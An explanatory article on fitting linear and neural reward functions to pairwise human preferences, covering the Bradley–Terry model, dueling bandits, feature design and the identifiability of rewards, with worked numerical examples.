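# Linear and neural reward functions in learning from human preferences

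## What is a latent reward function, and how is it learned from choices?

A latent reward function explains a person's choices by assigning a number to every option they might choose. The higher an option's number, the more often the person picks it. The numbers are latent because nobody observes them. An analyst sees only choices, such as a commuter taking the train instead of the bus or a reader preferring one chatbot answer to another, and infers numbers that would make those choices likely. Economists call these numbers utilities, and statisticians call them worths or strengths. Film recommendation, web search and language model training now use latent reward functions, largely because people find it easier to compare two things than to grade one on a scale.

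The reward function can take a simple linear form or a more flexible neural one. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features that the analyst fixed beforehand, while a neural reward is the output of a neural network that learns its own features during training. Both use the same choice model and the same criterion for a good fit.

### From a reward to a choice

Take a diner who has to choose between restaurants A and B. A feature map, written φ, turns the occasion and each restaurant into a list of numbers, here just two: the quality of the food, and the price relative to the diner's budget. Restaurant A has features (0.8, 0.4). Restaurant B, which is both worse and dearer, has (0.5, 0.8). The linear reward is

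$$r(x) = \theta^\top \phi(x),$$

where x stands for an option in its context and θ for the list of weights. If the diner's weights are 2 for quality and −1 for price, A has a reward of 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2 and B a reward of 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. The feature map may also do nothing at all, a special case that *Federated Linear Dueling Bandits* (2025) mentions, in which the raw description of the option already serves as the list of features.

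The diner will not choose A every time. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of choosing A depend on the two rewards as follows:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

With rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the probability of choosing the first option is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give one half, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, so we can learn only differences in reward from choices, not its overall level. For the same reason, the diner's age has no effect when used as a feature by itself, because it adds the same amount to both rewards. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) explains that a characteristic of the chooser can enter such a model only in combination with some characteristic of the options.

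A link function turns a reward difference into a probability. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The other common choice, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, is the cumulative normal distribution Φ. A reward difference of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73 under σ and 0.84 under Φ, mostly because the standard logistic distribution is more spread out than the standard normal. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models are usually very similar once the scale is fitted to the data.

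Each link can be derived from an assumption about where the randomness in choices comes from. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) attribute the randomness to differences between annotators. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each answer and always picks the answer with the higher total, so the choice looks random only because the analyst drew the annotator at random. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model, and if it follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's. Hamilton and colleagues recount an older explanation from psychology, in which an impression arises from many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of those stimuli, it is approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's model, and if it is the strongest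 of them, it leads to Bradley–Terry.

The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption. It forces odds to multiply along a chain, so if people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Because each option has a single score, the model also rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a table of preferences among n options has n(n − 1)/2 free probabilities, while the model has only n − 1 free scores. A neural network does not lift this restriction, because it still gives each option one score.

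### The loss, with one part to swap

To fit a reward, the learner looks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate. In practice it minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability. If $w_s$ is the option that won comparison s and $l_s$ the option that lost, the loss over n comparisons is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(w_s) - r(l_s)\big).$$

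For the two restaurants, a choice of A adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. A choice of B, which has a probability of only 0.27 under the model, adds −log 0.27, or 1.31. In machine learning, this loss is also called the cross-entropy loss.

Nothing so far depends on the form of r. For a linear reward the term inside σ becomes

$$\theta^\top \big(\phi(w_s) - \phi(l_s)\big),$$

and for a neural reward it becomes

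$$h(w_s; \theta) - h(l_s; \theta), \qquad h(x;\theta) = W_L\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cdots \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)\big),$$

where the matrices W hold the network's weights, θ now stands for all of those weights together, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, develop both versions side by side, and their two losses have the same shape. (Each carries an extra factor that corrects for choices that arrive late or never.) Apart from the reward function, the main difference lies in the penalty that keeps the parameters from wandering: it pulls the linear weights towards zero and the network's weights towards their starting values.

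The learning step is also nearly the same for linear and neural reward functions. When the diner picks A, gradient descent moves the linear weights along the feature difference, (0.3, −0.4), by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the diner had picked B, the weights would have moved the opposite way by an amount proportional to 0.73, a larger correction because B had the lower predicted probability. A network's step is scaled in the same way, but it replaces the fixed feature difference with the gradient of the output for A minus the gradient of the output for B. Each gradient is the direction in weight space that raises that output fastest, and it changes as the network trains.

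That change helps explain why the linear problem is convex and the neural problem is not. A loss is convex if a straight line joining any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. The function −log σ(z) is convex in z, and in the linear case the loss is also convex in the parameters because z is a weighted sum of them. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so it doesn't matter where the optimizer starts.

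Even a convex loss may not have a finite, unique minimum. If the compared options never differ in some feature, the loss is the same for every value of that feature's weight. And if one option in a tournament wins every comparison, Fang and colleagues note, the loss keeps falling as its score grows, so the best estimate is infinite. For the case where each option has its own score, not computed from features, they cite a 1957 result by Ford. It shows that the answer is finite and unique exactly when, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Adding a small penalty on the squared size of the scores ensures a finite and unique answer even when this condition fails.

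With a neural network, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters, because the parameters of one layer multiply the outputs of another. For example, consider the network h(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ReLU(w₂x), where x is a single number. Setting (w₁, v₁) = (1, 1) and (w₂, v₂) = (−1, −1) gives h(x) = x, and so does the same setting with the two hidden units exchanged. Halfway between these settings, all four weights are zero, so the network gives every option the same reward and each option in a comparison has probability 1/2 of being chosen. If the inputs are 1.2 and 0.2 and the first is chosen, the loss is 0.31 at both settings and 0.69 halfway between them, where a convex loss could be at most 0.31.

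Training a neural reward is therefore not guaranteed to find the best fit. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that it does. They include the shortfall in their analysis as a separate quantity, and their error bound holds only when that quantity is small enough. With a linear reward, the optimizer is guaranteed to find the best weighted sum of the given features, but that sum may be a poor reward if the features leave out what people care about.

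### Where the comparisons come from

The loss is computed from a fixed set of comparisons, but the learner may have had no control over which comparisons were collected, had some control, or incurred a penalty for each one.

In the simplest setting, the learner receives a fixed dataset. Sun and colleagues describe the usual dataset for language models, in which each record holds a prompt, two answers from the model, and a label for the answer the annotator preferred. They contrast it with data from chatbot arenas, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. One arena collected over 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, about 26,000 per chatbot, which is ample for estimating a separate score for each. Reward-modelling data are much sparser. Each answer typically appears once, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes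 on the order of N log N. Separate scores also wouldn't cover answers that nobody has judged yet. A reward function based on features of the answers helps with both problems, because it applies what it learns from some answers to others, including new ones.

In active learning, the learner chooses the questions. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) presents an algorithm, Neural-ADB, that picks both the context and the pair of options to show a person, then refits a network with the cross-entropy loss. The aim is to end up with an accurate reward function after few questions, so the only downside of asking about two bad restaurants is the time the person takes to answer.

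In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner's questions have consequences because people actually receive the options being compared. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a user who has just opened an app. It selects two options, called arms, and observes only which one the user prefers. It then adds the comparison to its history and refits the reward function before the next round.

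The standard measure of success in a bandit is regret, the reward lost by not offering the best option. Two options are on offer in each round, so there are two common ways to count. If x* is the best option available and x₁ and x₂ are the two that the learner selects, then

$$\text{average regret} = r(x^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x_1) + r(x_2)\big), \qquad \text{weak regret} = r(x^*) - \max\{r(x_1), r(x_2)\}.$$

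Suppose there is a third restaurant, C, with a reward of −0.8. Offering A and B gives an average regret of 0.5 and a weak regret of zero, while offering B and C gives an average regret of 1.5 and a weak regret of 1. Average regret is zero only if the learner offers A twice, but comparing A with itself gives no information, so the learner can't learn without incurring average regret. Wang and colleagues don't divide by two, so their figures are twice the usual ones.

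Whether to use average or weak regret depends on who is affected by the worse option. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) uses clinical trials as an example where average regret fits, because the patient given the worse treatment suffers regardless of how the other patient does. Weak regret fits when a reader sees two recommended articles and opens the better one.

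Weak regret is never larger than average regret, and for a fixed list of options it can be much smaller. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives an algorithm whose total expected weak regret stays below a constant however long it runs. The paper's bound for strong regret, which like average regret is zero only when both options are the best one, grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This advantage does not carry over to contextual problems with a linear reward. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022) proves that in this setting every learner has a worst-case weak regret of at least order √(dT) over T rounds with d features, the same order as an earlier lower bound for average regret. In either case, a good learner should have sublinear regret, meaning that total regret divided by T shrinks to zero as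 T grows.

### From handwriting samples to language models

The idea began as a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) considers an observer who compares handwriting specimens for excellence and does not always judge the same pair the same way. Thurstone supposed that the impression each specimen produces varies from one occasion to the next, and he spaced the specimens on a scale so that this variation was normally distributed. In the simplest version, where the impressions of all specimens vary equally, the distance between two specimens is 1.4142 times the normal deviate for the share of judgments favouring the better one. If that share is 73%, they are about 0.87 apart. The normal curve is part of the scale's definition for one observer, but for a group it is an assumption that could be false, and Thurstone thought it safe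 only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimens. Anyone who pools the choices of many annotators today makes a similar assumption.

The logistic version also dates from the late 1920s, when Ernst Zermelo devised it to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it is named after them.

All this work gave each object its own score. Springall (1973), in *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, replaced the separate scores with a weighted sum of the objects' features, which is the modern form of the linear reward, and applied the method to food testing. Cattelan's review illustrates the benefit of features with data from 303 Viennese students who compared six foreign universities. With one score per university, the estimated probability that a student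 prefers London to Paris is 0.66. With features for the universities' specialities and the students' languages and subjects, the estimate depends on the student. A student who studies management and knows both English and French has an estimated probability of 0.46 of preferring London, 0.41 of preferring Paris, and otherwise has no preference. For a student who knows both languages but has a different main subject, the probabilities are 0.55 for London and 0.33 for Paris.

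Economists also developed much the same model. Daniel McFadden drew on Thurstone and the psychologist Duncan Luce to model choices among any finite number of alternatives, work that the Nobel Foundation's page *Daniel L. McFadden* dates to the 1970s. With two alternatives and a weighted sum of their attributes, McFadden's conditional logit is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, McFadden's team applied the model to survey data on individual travellers and forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. A forecast of the total can be accurate even when the weights are wrong, if their errors cancel. McFadden conceded in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness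 to walk to a station and their use of buses.

Statisticians tried rewards more flexible than a weighted sum well before deep learning. In 1993, De Soete and Winsberg replaced the sum with splines, which are smooth curves joined end to end. Cattelan noted in 2012 that such models might need large datasets to estimate the curves reliably, and that nobody had studied this. Later work used neural networks instead, with Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work among the early prominent examples. Fang and colleagues now present a neural reward that takes a prompt and its answer as the standard formulation for language models trained on human preferences. The theory came later, and Sun and colleagues describe their 2024 analysis as the first asymptotic theory for neural Bradley–Terry rewards of this kind, meaning an account of how the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

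## What can a linear reward express, and what does a neural one add?

For the diner with weights of 2 for quality and −1 for price, raising a restaurant's food quality by 0.1 adds 0.2 to its reward, whether the meal is cheap or expensive and whether the food was poor or already excellent. The weighted sum therefore makes two assumptions, either of which real preferences can violate. The first is additivity, which means that one feature's contribution does not depend on the values of the others. It also assumes proportionality, which means that equal changes in a feature change the reward by the same amount anywhere in the feature's range.

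### When do preferences add up?

Decision analysts, who build scoring formulas for complicated choices, often keep additivity and drop proportionality. Their additive value function is

$$v(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x_i),$$

where each $v_i$ can be any curve. A linear reward on raw features is the special case $v_i(x_i) = \theta_i x_i$. The additive form can be very large: Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe one with 134 attributes, which analysts built to compare 43 system concepts for the US Air Force.

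If at least three attributes matter and a person's preferences are continuous, an additive value function can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy mutual preferential independence. This condition applies to any two options that differ only within one group of attributes and share the same values on the rest. The person's preference between them must stay the same when the shared values change, and this must hold for every group of attributes. Debreu proved the result in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa presented it to decision analysts in a 1976 book. With only two attributes, additivity requires a stronger condition on trade-offs.

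Interactions that break the condition are easy to find. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* gives the example of a gourmet who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. To match these preferences, an additive formula would have to value red wine above white when both meals contain beef and white above red when both contain fish, which is impossible whatever curves we choose.

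Saturation is a milder problem. Bouyssou and Pirlot also describe a person who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jackets to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If a pair of trousers has weight a and a jacket has weight b, the first preference requires a > b and the second requires b > a, so no reward that is linear in the quantities fits both preferences. An additive reward with diminishing returns can fit both, such as 1.1 times the square root of the number of pairs of trousers plus the square root of the number of jackets. It gives 1.91 against 1.73 for the first comparison and 3.64 against 2.69 for the second.

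The Bradley–Terry model needs more than the right order, because it turns the size of each reward difference into a probability. Smith and Dyer's example of years lived in a given state of health shows why this matters. The value is

$$v = q \times \sqrt{l} \times u(c),$$

where q is the quality of health from 0 to 1, l the number of years and u(c) a function of yearly consumption. These preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the order of the options. The logarithm does change the differences, though. Suppose that u(c) = 1 and that a person's choices follow Bradley–Terry with v as the reward. Improving q from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.8 to the reward of a 4-year life and 2 to that of a 25-year life, so the person picks the healthier option with a probability of 0.69 in one case and 0.88 in the other. In the logarithmic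 version, the improvement adds the same amount in both cases, so the predicted probabilities must be equal.

The missing condition, which Smith and Dyer call difference independence, is that the gain from improving one attribute must be the same at every level of the other attributes. They state it for judgements of how much better one option is than another. Under Bradley–Terry, it becomes a condition on how often people choose each option, so comparisons can test it.

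Some reward functions fall between a full sum and an unrestricted function. Bacchus and Grove (2013) study conditional additive independence, in which groups of attributes contribute separately once the values of certain other attributes are fixed. For a meal, this might mean one joint term for the dish and the wine, plus a separate term for dessert. They show that an undirected graph can always represent these separations exactly.

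### A squared reward and its features

In the meal example, a linear reward can still learn something, such as how much the gourmet likes beef. In the worst case it learns nothing at all. Verma and colleagues test their bandit algorithms on the reward

$$r(x) = 10\,(x^\top\theta)^2,$$

where x holds five features, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and θ is now a hidden direction. An option is good if it lies far from zero along that direction, on either side, as for a diner who enjoys both very plain and very elaborate cooking but nothing in between.

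If x·θ is 0.5 for one option and 0.1 for another, their rewards are 2.5 and 0.1, so the person chooses the first with a probability of 0.92. Flipping the sign of every feature in both options changes neither the rewards nor this probability, but it reverses the prediction of a linear reward β·x. If the linear reward gives the first option a probability of 0.92 in the original pair, it gives it 0.08 in the flipped pair. Its average loss over the two pairs is then 1.29, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% each time.

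The same holds for every choice of weights. Let L(β) be the expected loss over randomly drawn pairs. Each pair is as likely as its flipped version, and flipping both options changes the linear predictions in the same way as flipping the sign of β. So L(β) = L(−β). Because the loss is also convex, its value at zero, midway between β and −β, is at most the average of its values at those two points:

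$$L(0) \le \tfrac{1}{2}L(\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(-\beta) = L(\beta).$$

The best weights are therefore all zero, and the best linear reward on the raw features gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen in every comparison. A small sample may produce non-zero weights by chance, but they shrink towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The proof uses only the fact that r(x) = r(−x), so it also covers Verma and colleagues' other test reward, cos(3x·θ). Their linear bandit learners fail on both functions.

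The failure depends on the inputs being symmetric about zero. With a single feature ranging from 0 to 1, the square would increase over the whole range, and a linear reward would rank every pair correctly, although it would get some of the probabilities wrong. The example is a worst case and is little evidence of how badly linear rewards do on typical data.

A different set of features removes the problem entirely. With two inputs and θ = (1, −0.5), the reward is

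$$10\,(x_1 - 0.5x_2)^2 = 10x_1^2 - 10x_1x_2 + 2.5x_2^2,$$

which is a weighted sum of the three products x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². A learner that receives these products as features has a convex problem again, and the true reward is among its candidates. "Linear" is therefore a claim about the chosen features, and to say that someone's preferences are linear means little until the features are named.

With d inputs, there are d(d + 1)/2 products of two inputs, including squares. That is 15 products for 5 inputs and about 8.4 million for 4,096, the width of the internal representation in some language models. These products may not be enough. The power series of cos(3z) starts with 1 − 4.5z² + 3.4z⁴ and never ends, so no finite set of products gives the cosine reward exactly. Adding the z⁴ term would require another 70 products of four inputs when there are 5 inputs, and about 12 trillion when there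 are 4,096.

### Features that come from training

A neural reward learns its features from the comparisons. The ReLU network from the previous section can be written in two parts:

$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\psi_j(x), \qquad \psi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)\big).$$

The function ψ turns the input into m features, and the last layer, a linear head, adds them up with weights $v_j$. A neural reward is therefore a linear reward whose features are learned and can be complicated functions of the inputs. Verma and colleagues use a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each. With five inputs, and leaving out constant terms, this network has 2,800 weights, of which 2,750 produce the features and 50 combine them.

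Two hidden units are enough to rank every option correctly under the squared reward, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\theta^\top x) = |\theta^\top x|,$$

and the absolute value puts options in the same order as the square. With 4,096 inputs, these two units have 8,192 input weights, compared with 8.4 million weights for the products. The network can be so much smaller because the reward depends on a single direction. The expanded linear reward has a separate weight for every product and no way to use the fact that 4,096 numbers determine them all.

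To also match the choice probabilities, the network needs more units, which approximate the square with short straight pieces. Pieces 0.1 wide stay within 0.025 of 10z², where z is x·θ and lies between −1 and 1. The units must switch on at different values of z, which requires constant terms or, equivalently, an extra input that always equals 1. Without constant terms, doubling the inputs of a ReLU network doubles its output, but it should quadruple to match the squared reward. With constant terms and enough units, a ReLU network can approximate any continuous reward over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes.

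Kernel models and frozen network features lie between a hand-made feature map and a fully trained network. A kernel measures the similarity of two options by computing the dot product of their expanded features without computing the features themselves. If those features are all the products of two inputs, with products of different inputs scaled by √2, the kernel is (x·x′)². With 4,096 inputs, the kernel takes 4,096 multiplications, some additions and one squaring, while computing the features would take 8.4 million products for each option. The reward of a new option is a weighted sum of its similarities to the options in earlier comparisons. Frozen features come from a network trained for another purpose, often a language model, and the comparisons determine only the weights of a new linear head.

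| Approach | Source of the features | What the comparisons determine | Result for the squared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features | A designer | One weight per feature | 50% on every pair if the features are the raw inputs |
| Expanded features | A fixed rule, such as all products of two inputs | One weight per product | Exact form available, with 15 weights for 5 inputs |
| Kernel | A fixed similarity measure | One coefficient per option seen so far | Exact form available with (x·x′)² |
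| Frozen network features | A network trained for another purpose | The linear head | Good only if the features preserve (x·θ)² |
| Full training | The comparisons themselves | All the network's weights | Close approximation if training succeeds |

Only training the full network gives up convexity. Verma and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is justified because Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic kernel models, lack the expressive power for highly complex functions. That depends on the kernel, since some common kernels can, like neural networks, approximate any continuous reward over a bounded range. The more important difference is that a kernel fixes in advance which options count as similar, while a network can learn this from the comparisons.

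Verma and colleagues base their proof on the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network whose weights stay close to their starting values. The output of such a network is almost a linear function of its weights, with the gradients at the starting point as features. Those gradients don't depend on the comparisons, so in this limit the network doesn't learn its features from the data and belongs with the kernels in the table.

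### Should the non-linearity go into the features?

Some researchers prefer to keep the reward linear and let a designer put any non-linearity into the features. An early example is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which infers a reward from observed optimal behaviour instead of comparisons. For large or infinite sets of states, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, explains that the long-run value of any policy is then also linear in the weights, so a linear program can find them. Because there may be no weights that give the true reward, the method allows solutions that violate some constraints but penalizes the violations.

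Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat highway driving as a trade-off among features such as collisions and keeping to the middle lane. They prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus an error, their learner does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in any state. This guarantee is useful when the features are nearly right, but it would be weak for the squared reward, because any weighted sum of the raw inputs is off by at least half the reward's range somewhere.

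Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, make the most detailed recent case for linear rewards, and focus largely on how to choose the features. They start with a list of objectives and repeatedly ask why each one matters. For a car journey, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes both matter because they save money, so one variable, the trip's cost in dollars, replaces both. They then remove variables that are redundant because other variables cause them, and learn the remaining weights by asking a person to choose between invented trips.

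The geometry of this last step depends on linearity. Suppose the features are minutes saved and dollars saved. A person who would rather save 10 minutes than $5 values a minute at more than 50 cents. In general, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the origin, and the next question is chosen to cut the remaining region roughly in half. Shi and Knox also cite interpretability as a reason to use linear rewards, and they credit Ng and Russell with arguing that linear rewards are generally sufficient because the basis functions can capture non-linear effects. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) holds that weighted sums of interpretable features are a natural approximation in many real tasks. Linearity also makes one step of that paper's optimization a standard convex problem.

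The way the method picks its questions guarantees that the answers never conflict, which Shi and Knox present as an advantage. Each question divides the region of weights that are still possible, so some weights remain whichever answer the person gives. But if a traveller values a minute at $2 when late for a flight and at 20 cents otherwise, the method would still settle on some fixed value per minute, and the answers would not reveal the mistake. A designer who thought of it could add minutes saved when late as a separate feature. The paper covers only the process and its theory, so it offers no evidence on how often designers think of such features.

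Another argument for linearity comes from tasks with many steps. Successor features store the expected future total of each feature under a given course of action. If the reward is linear in the features, multiplying these totals by the weights gives the expected future reward, so the stored totals can be reused when the weights change. This doesn't work for a non-linear function of the features. Suppose the first step of a task yields the features (1, 0) and the second yields (0, 1), for totals of (1, 1). Adding the two features gives 2 whether one does it at each step and sums the results or does it once on the totals. Multiplying them gives 0 at each step but 1 on the totals. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that the best course of action under a non-linear function can therefore depend on the stage at which one applies it.

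Successor features only require the reward to be linear in some features, which a network can learn. Shi and Knox's geometry also works with learned features once the network is frozen. So neither argument is a reason to design the features by hand. Computational feasibility is also a weaker argument than it was in 2000. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) lists several projects that had already used neural networks to represent the reward in inverse reinforcement learning.

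Interpretability is a better argument for hand-made features, but it only holds when there are few of them. A person can easily check a price per minute, but not 8.4 million weights on products of inputs. Designers also have to know what matters before they see the comparisons. They can do this for a car journey, where time, cost and safety cover much of what a passenger cares about. It is much harder when comparing two answers to a medical question, because the value of an extra paragraph depends on whether it is true, whether the reader already knows it and what the rest of the answer says.

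## What do comparisons reveal about the reward, and what do they leave open?

Some facts about the true reward can't be learned from any number of comparisons, even when the model contains that reward. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a looser definition for whole reward functions, requiring only that unlimited comparisons covering every pair contain enough information to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Both definitions concern the choice model and the data, so a better optimizer can't recover what isn't identifiable.

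### Constants and scale

Choices depend only on reward differences, so we can add the same constant to every reward without changing any prediction. When comparisons never cross contexts, we can also add a different constant in each context. Suppose a diner compares lunch places only with lunch places and dinner places only with dinner places. If the lunch rewards are 1.2 and 0.2 and the dinner rewards are 3 and 2, lowering the dinner rewards to −7 and −8 doesn't change the predicted choices. So we can't learn from these choices whether the diner prefers the best lunch to the worst dinner.

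This is the normal situation for language models, because annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. With such data, a reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for a program doesn't mean that the poem answers its prompt better than the program answers its own. The free constants don't affect which of several answers to one prompt gets the highest reward, but they do affect which answers a developer discards when using the same reward threshold for every prompt.

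This gap is easy to overlook because linear and neural rewards both assign a number to every option. A linear reward on quality and price will rank a lunch against a dinner as if the occasion itself added nothing. A neural reward will also rank them, but the ranking depends on the network's starting weights and on how it happens to generalize.

Two options share a constant if a chain of comparisons in the data links them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if such chains link all the options and some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities, those scores are unique up to a single constant. The log-odds of each comparison give the reward difference between its two options, and adding these differences along a chain gives the difference between the options at its ends. If the options fall into unconnected groups, each group has its own constant, as *Uncertainty-Normalized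 Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes. For example, if the data compare lunches only with lunches and dinners only with dinners, comparing one lunch with one dinner often enough would join the two groups.

Comparing against an option with a known reward fixes the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows this for tasks with many steps, in which people compare pieces of behaviour. If these pieces include single steps and an empty piece, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every possible step, because the empty piece earns zero. If people compare only runs that begin at the starting state, some reward can move from one step to another without changing any predicted choice.

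The scale depends on what we know about the link function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% preference means a reward difference of 1. Now suppose that the noise in people's choices has an unknown size s, so that

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{s}\right).$$

A difference of 1 with s = 1 and a difference of 10 with s = 10 both give 73%. We can set s = 1 by convention, but we can't infer its value from the choices. We would know even less without any noise. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* explains that if people always chose the better option, their choices would reveal only the order of the options.

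The same problem arises when a network learns the noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a network that outputs an average reward r and a standard deviation s for each answer. The probability of preferring A to B is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2 + s(B)^2}}\right),$$

which stays the same if we multiply every r and every s by the same positive number. Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for each single answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes them 84% and 50% of the time. Only an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fit both figures. If it passed the low threshold 69% of the time instead, the average would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. In the paper's experiments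 on language data, these labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the resulting scale was not a human one.

Known handicaps can also fix the scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* analyses a model that subtracts a known amount c, in reward units, from each reward difference and divides the result by an unknown scale q. Take the scores for A against B, B against C and A against C. Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves

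$$-\frac{c_{AB} + c_{BC} - c_{AC}}{q},$$

which gives q unless the known amounts cancel too.

We may also know only that the link function rises with the reward difference, not its shape. If the same link applies to every comparison, a more lopsided split between two options still means a larger difference in reward, so we can use the choices to rank the differences by size. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Suppes and Winet that this ranking determines the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. The theorem requires a rich set of options, for instance one with an option roughly halfway between any two others.

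For a single person, the missing scale rarely matters, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which option or gamble has the highest expected reward. It matters when we add up several people's rewards, because if we set s = 1 for everyone, people who choose more consistently will seem to care more.

### Which weights can the data determine?

For a linear reward, the question is which directions the feature differences cover. Weights θ and θ + v predict the same choice between A and B exactly when

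$$v^\top\big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big) = 0.$$

If this holds for every pair in the data, no number of further comparisons of the same kind will tell the two apart. To check for such a v, we average the products of the feature differences into a matrix,

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(A) - \phi(B))(\phi(A) - \phi(B))^\top\big].$$

Then $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average squared difference along v. The weights are identifiable exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is positive, meaning that every direction has some compared options that differ along it. The weight on the diner's age, from the first section, is not identifiable because the age is the same for both restaurants in any comparison.

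A harder case to notice is one in which two features both vary, but always together. Suppose a language model's longer answers are also its more polite ones. We measure length in hundreds of words and politeness in points, and in every collected pair one answer is 50 words longer and half a point more polite than the other. Annotators' true weights are −1 for length and 3 for politeness, so they would rather have short answers but care more about politeness. The reward difference is

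$$-1 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

and they choose the longer answer 73% of the time. Any two weights that add up to 2 give the same result. The matrix Σ has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0, and the zero belongs to the direction (1, −1), which raises one weight and lowers the other.

The table shows how often people will choose the first answer of a new pair, according to three sets of weights that all fit the data perfectly.

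| First answer compared with the second | True weights (−1, 3) | Equal weights (1, 1) | Length only (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer, 1 point more polite | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 50 words longer, equally polite | 38% | 62% | 73% |
| Equally long, half a point more polite | 82% | 62% | 50% |
| 50 words longer, half a point less polite | 12% | 50% | 73% |

Predictions stay correct as long as length and politeness rise together, even when the differences are larger than any in the data. They fail when one changes without the other. For example, both wrong sets of weights favour making an answer longer but no more polite, which the annotators dislike.

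In practice, a learner would probably end up near equal weights, (1, 1). Gradient descent that starts from zero changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and a small penalty on squared weights also favours (1, 1) over (2, 0). The penalty makes the answer unique, but the annotators' choices fit (2, 0) equally well. A better solution is to collect a different kind of pair, such as a long, curt answer against a short, polite one. If people choose the long one 12% of the time, as in the last row, the weight for length must be 4 below the weight for politeness. Since the two weights add up to 2, length must have a weight of −1 and politeness a weight of 3.

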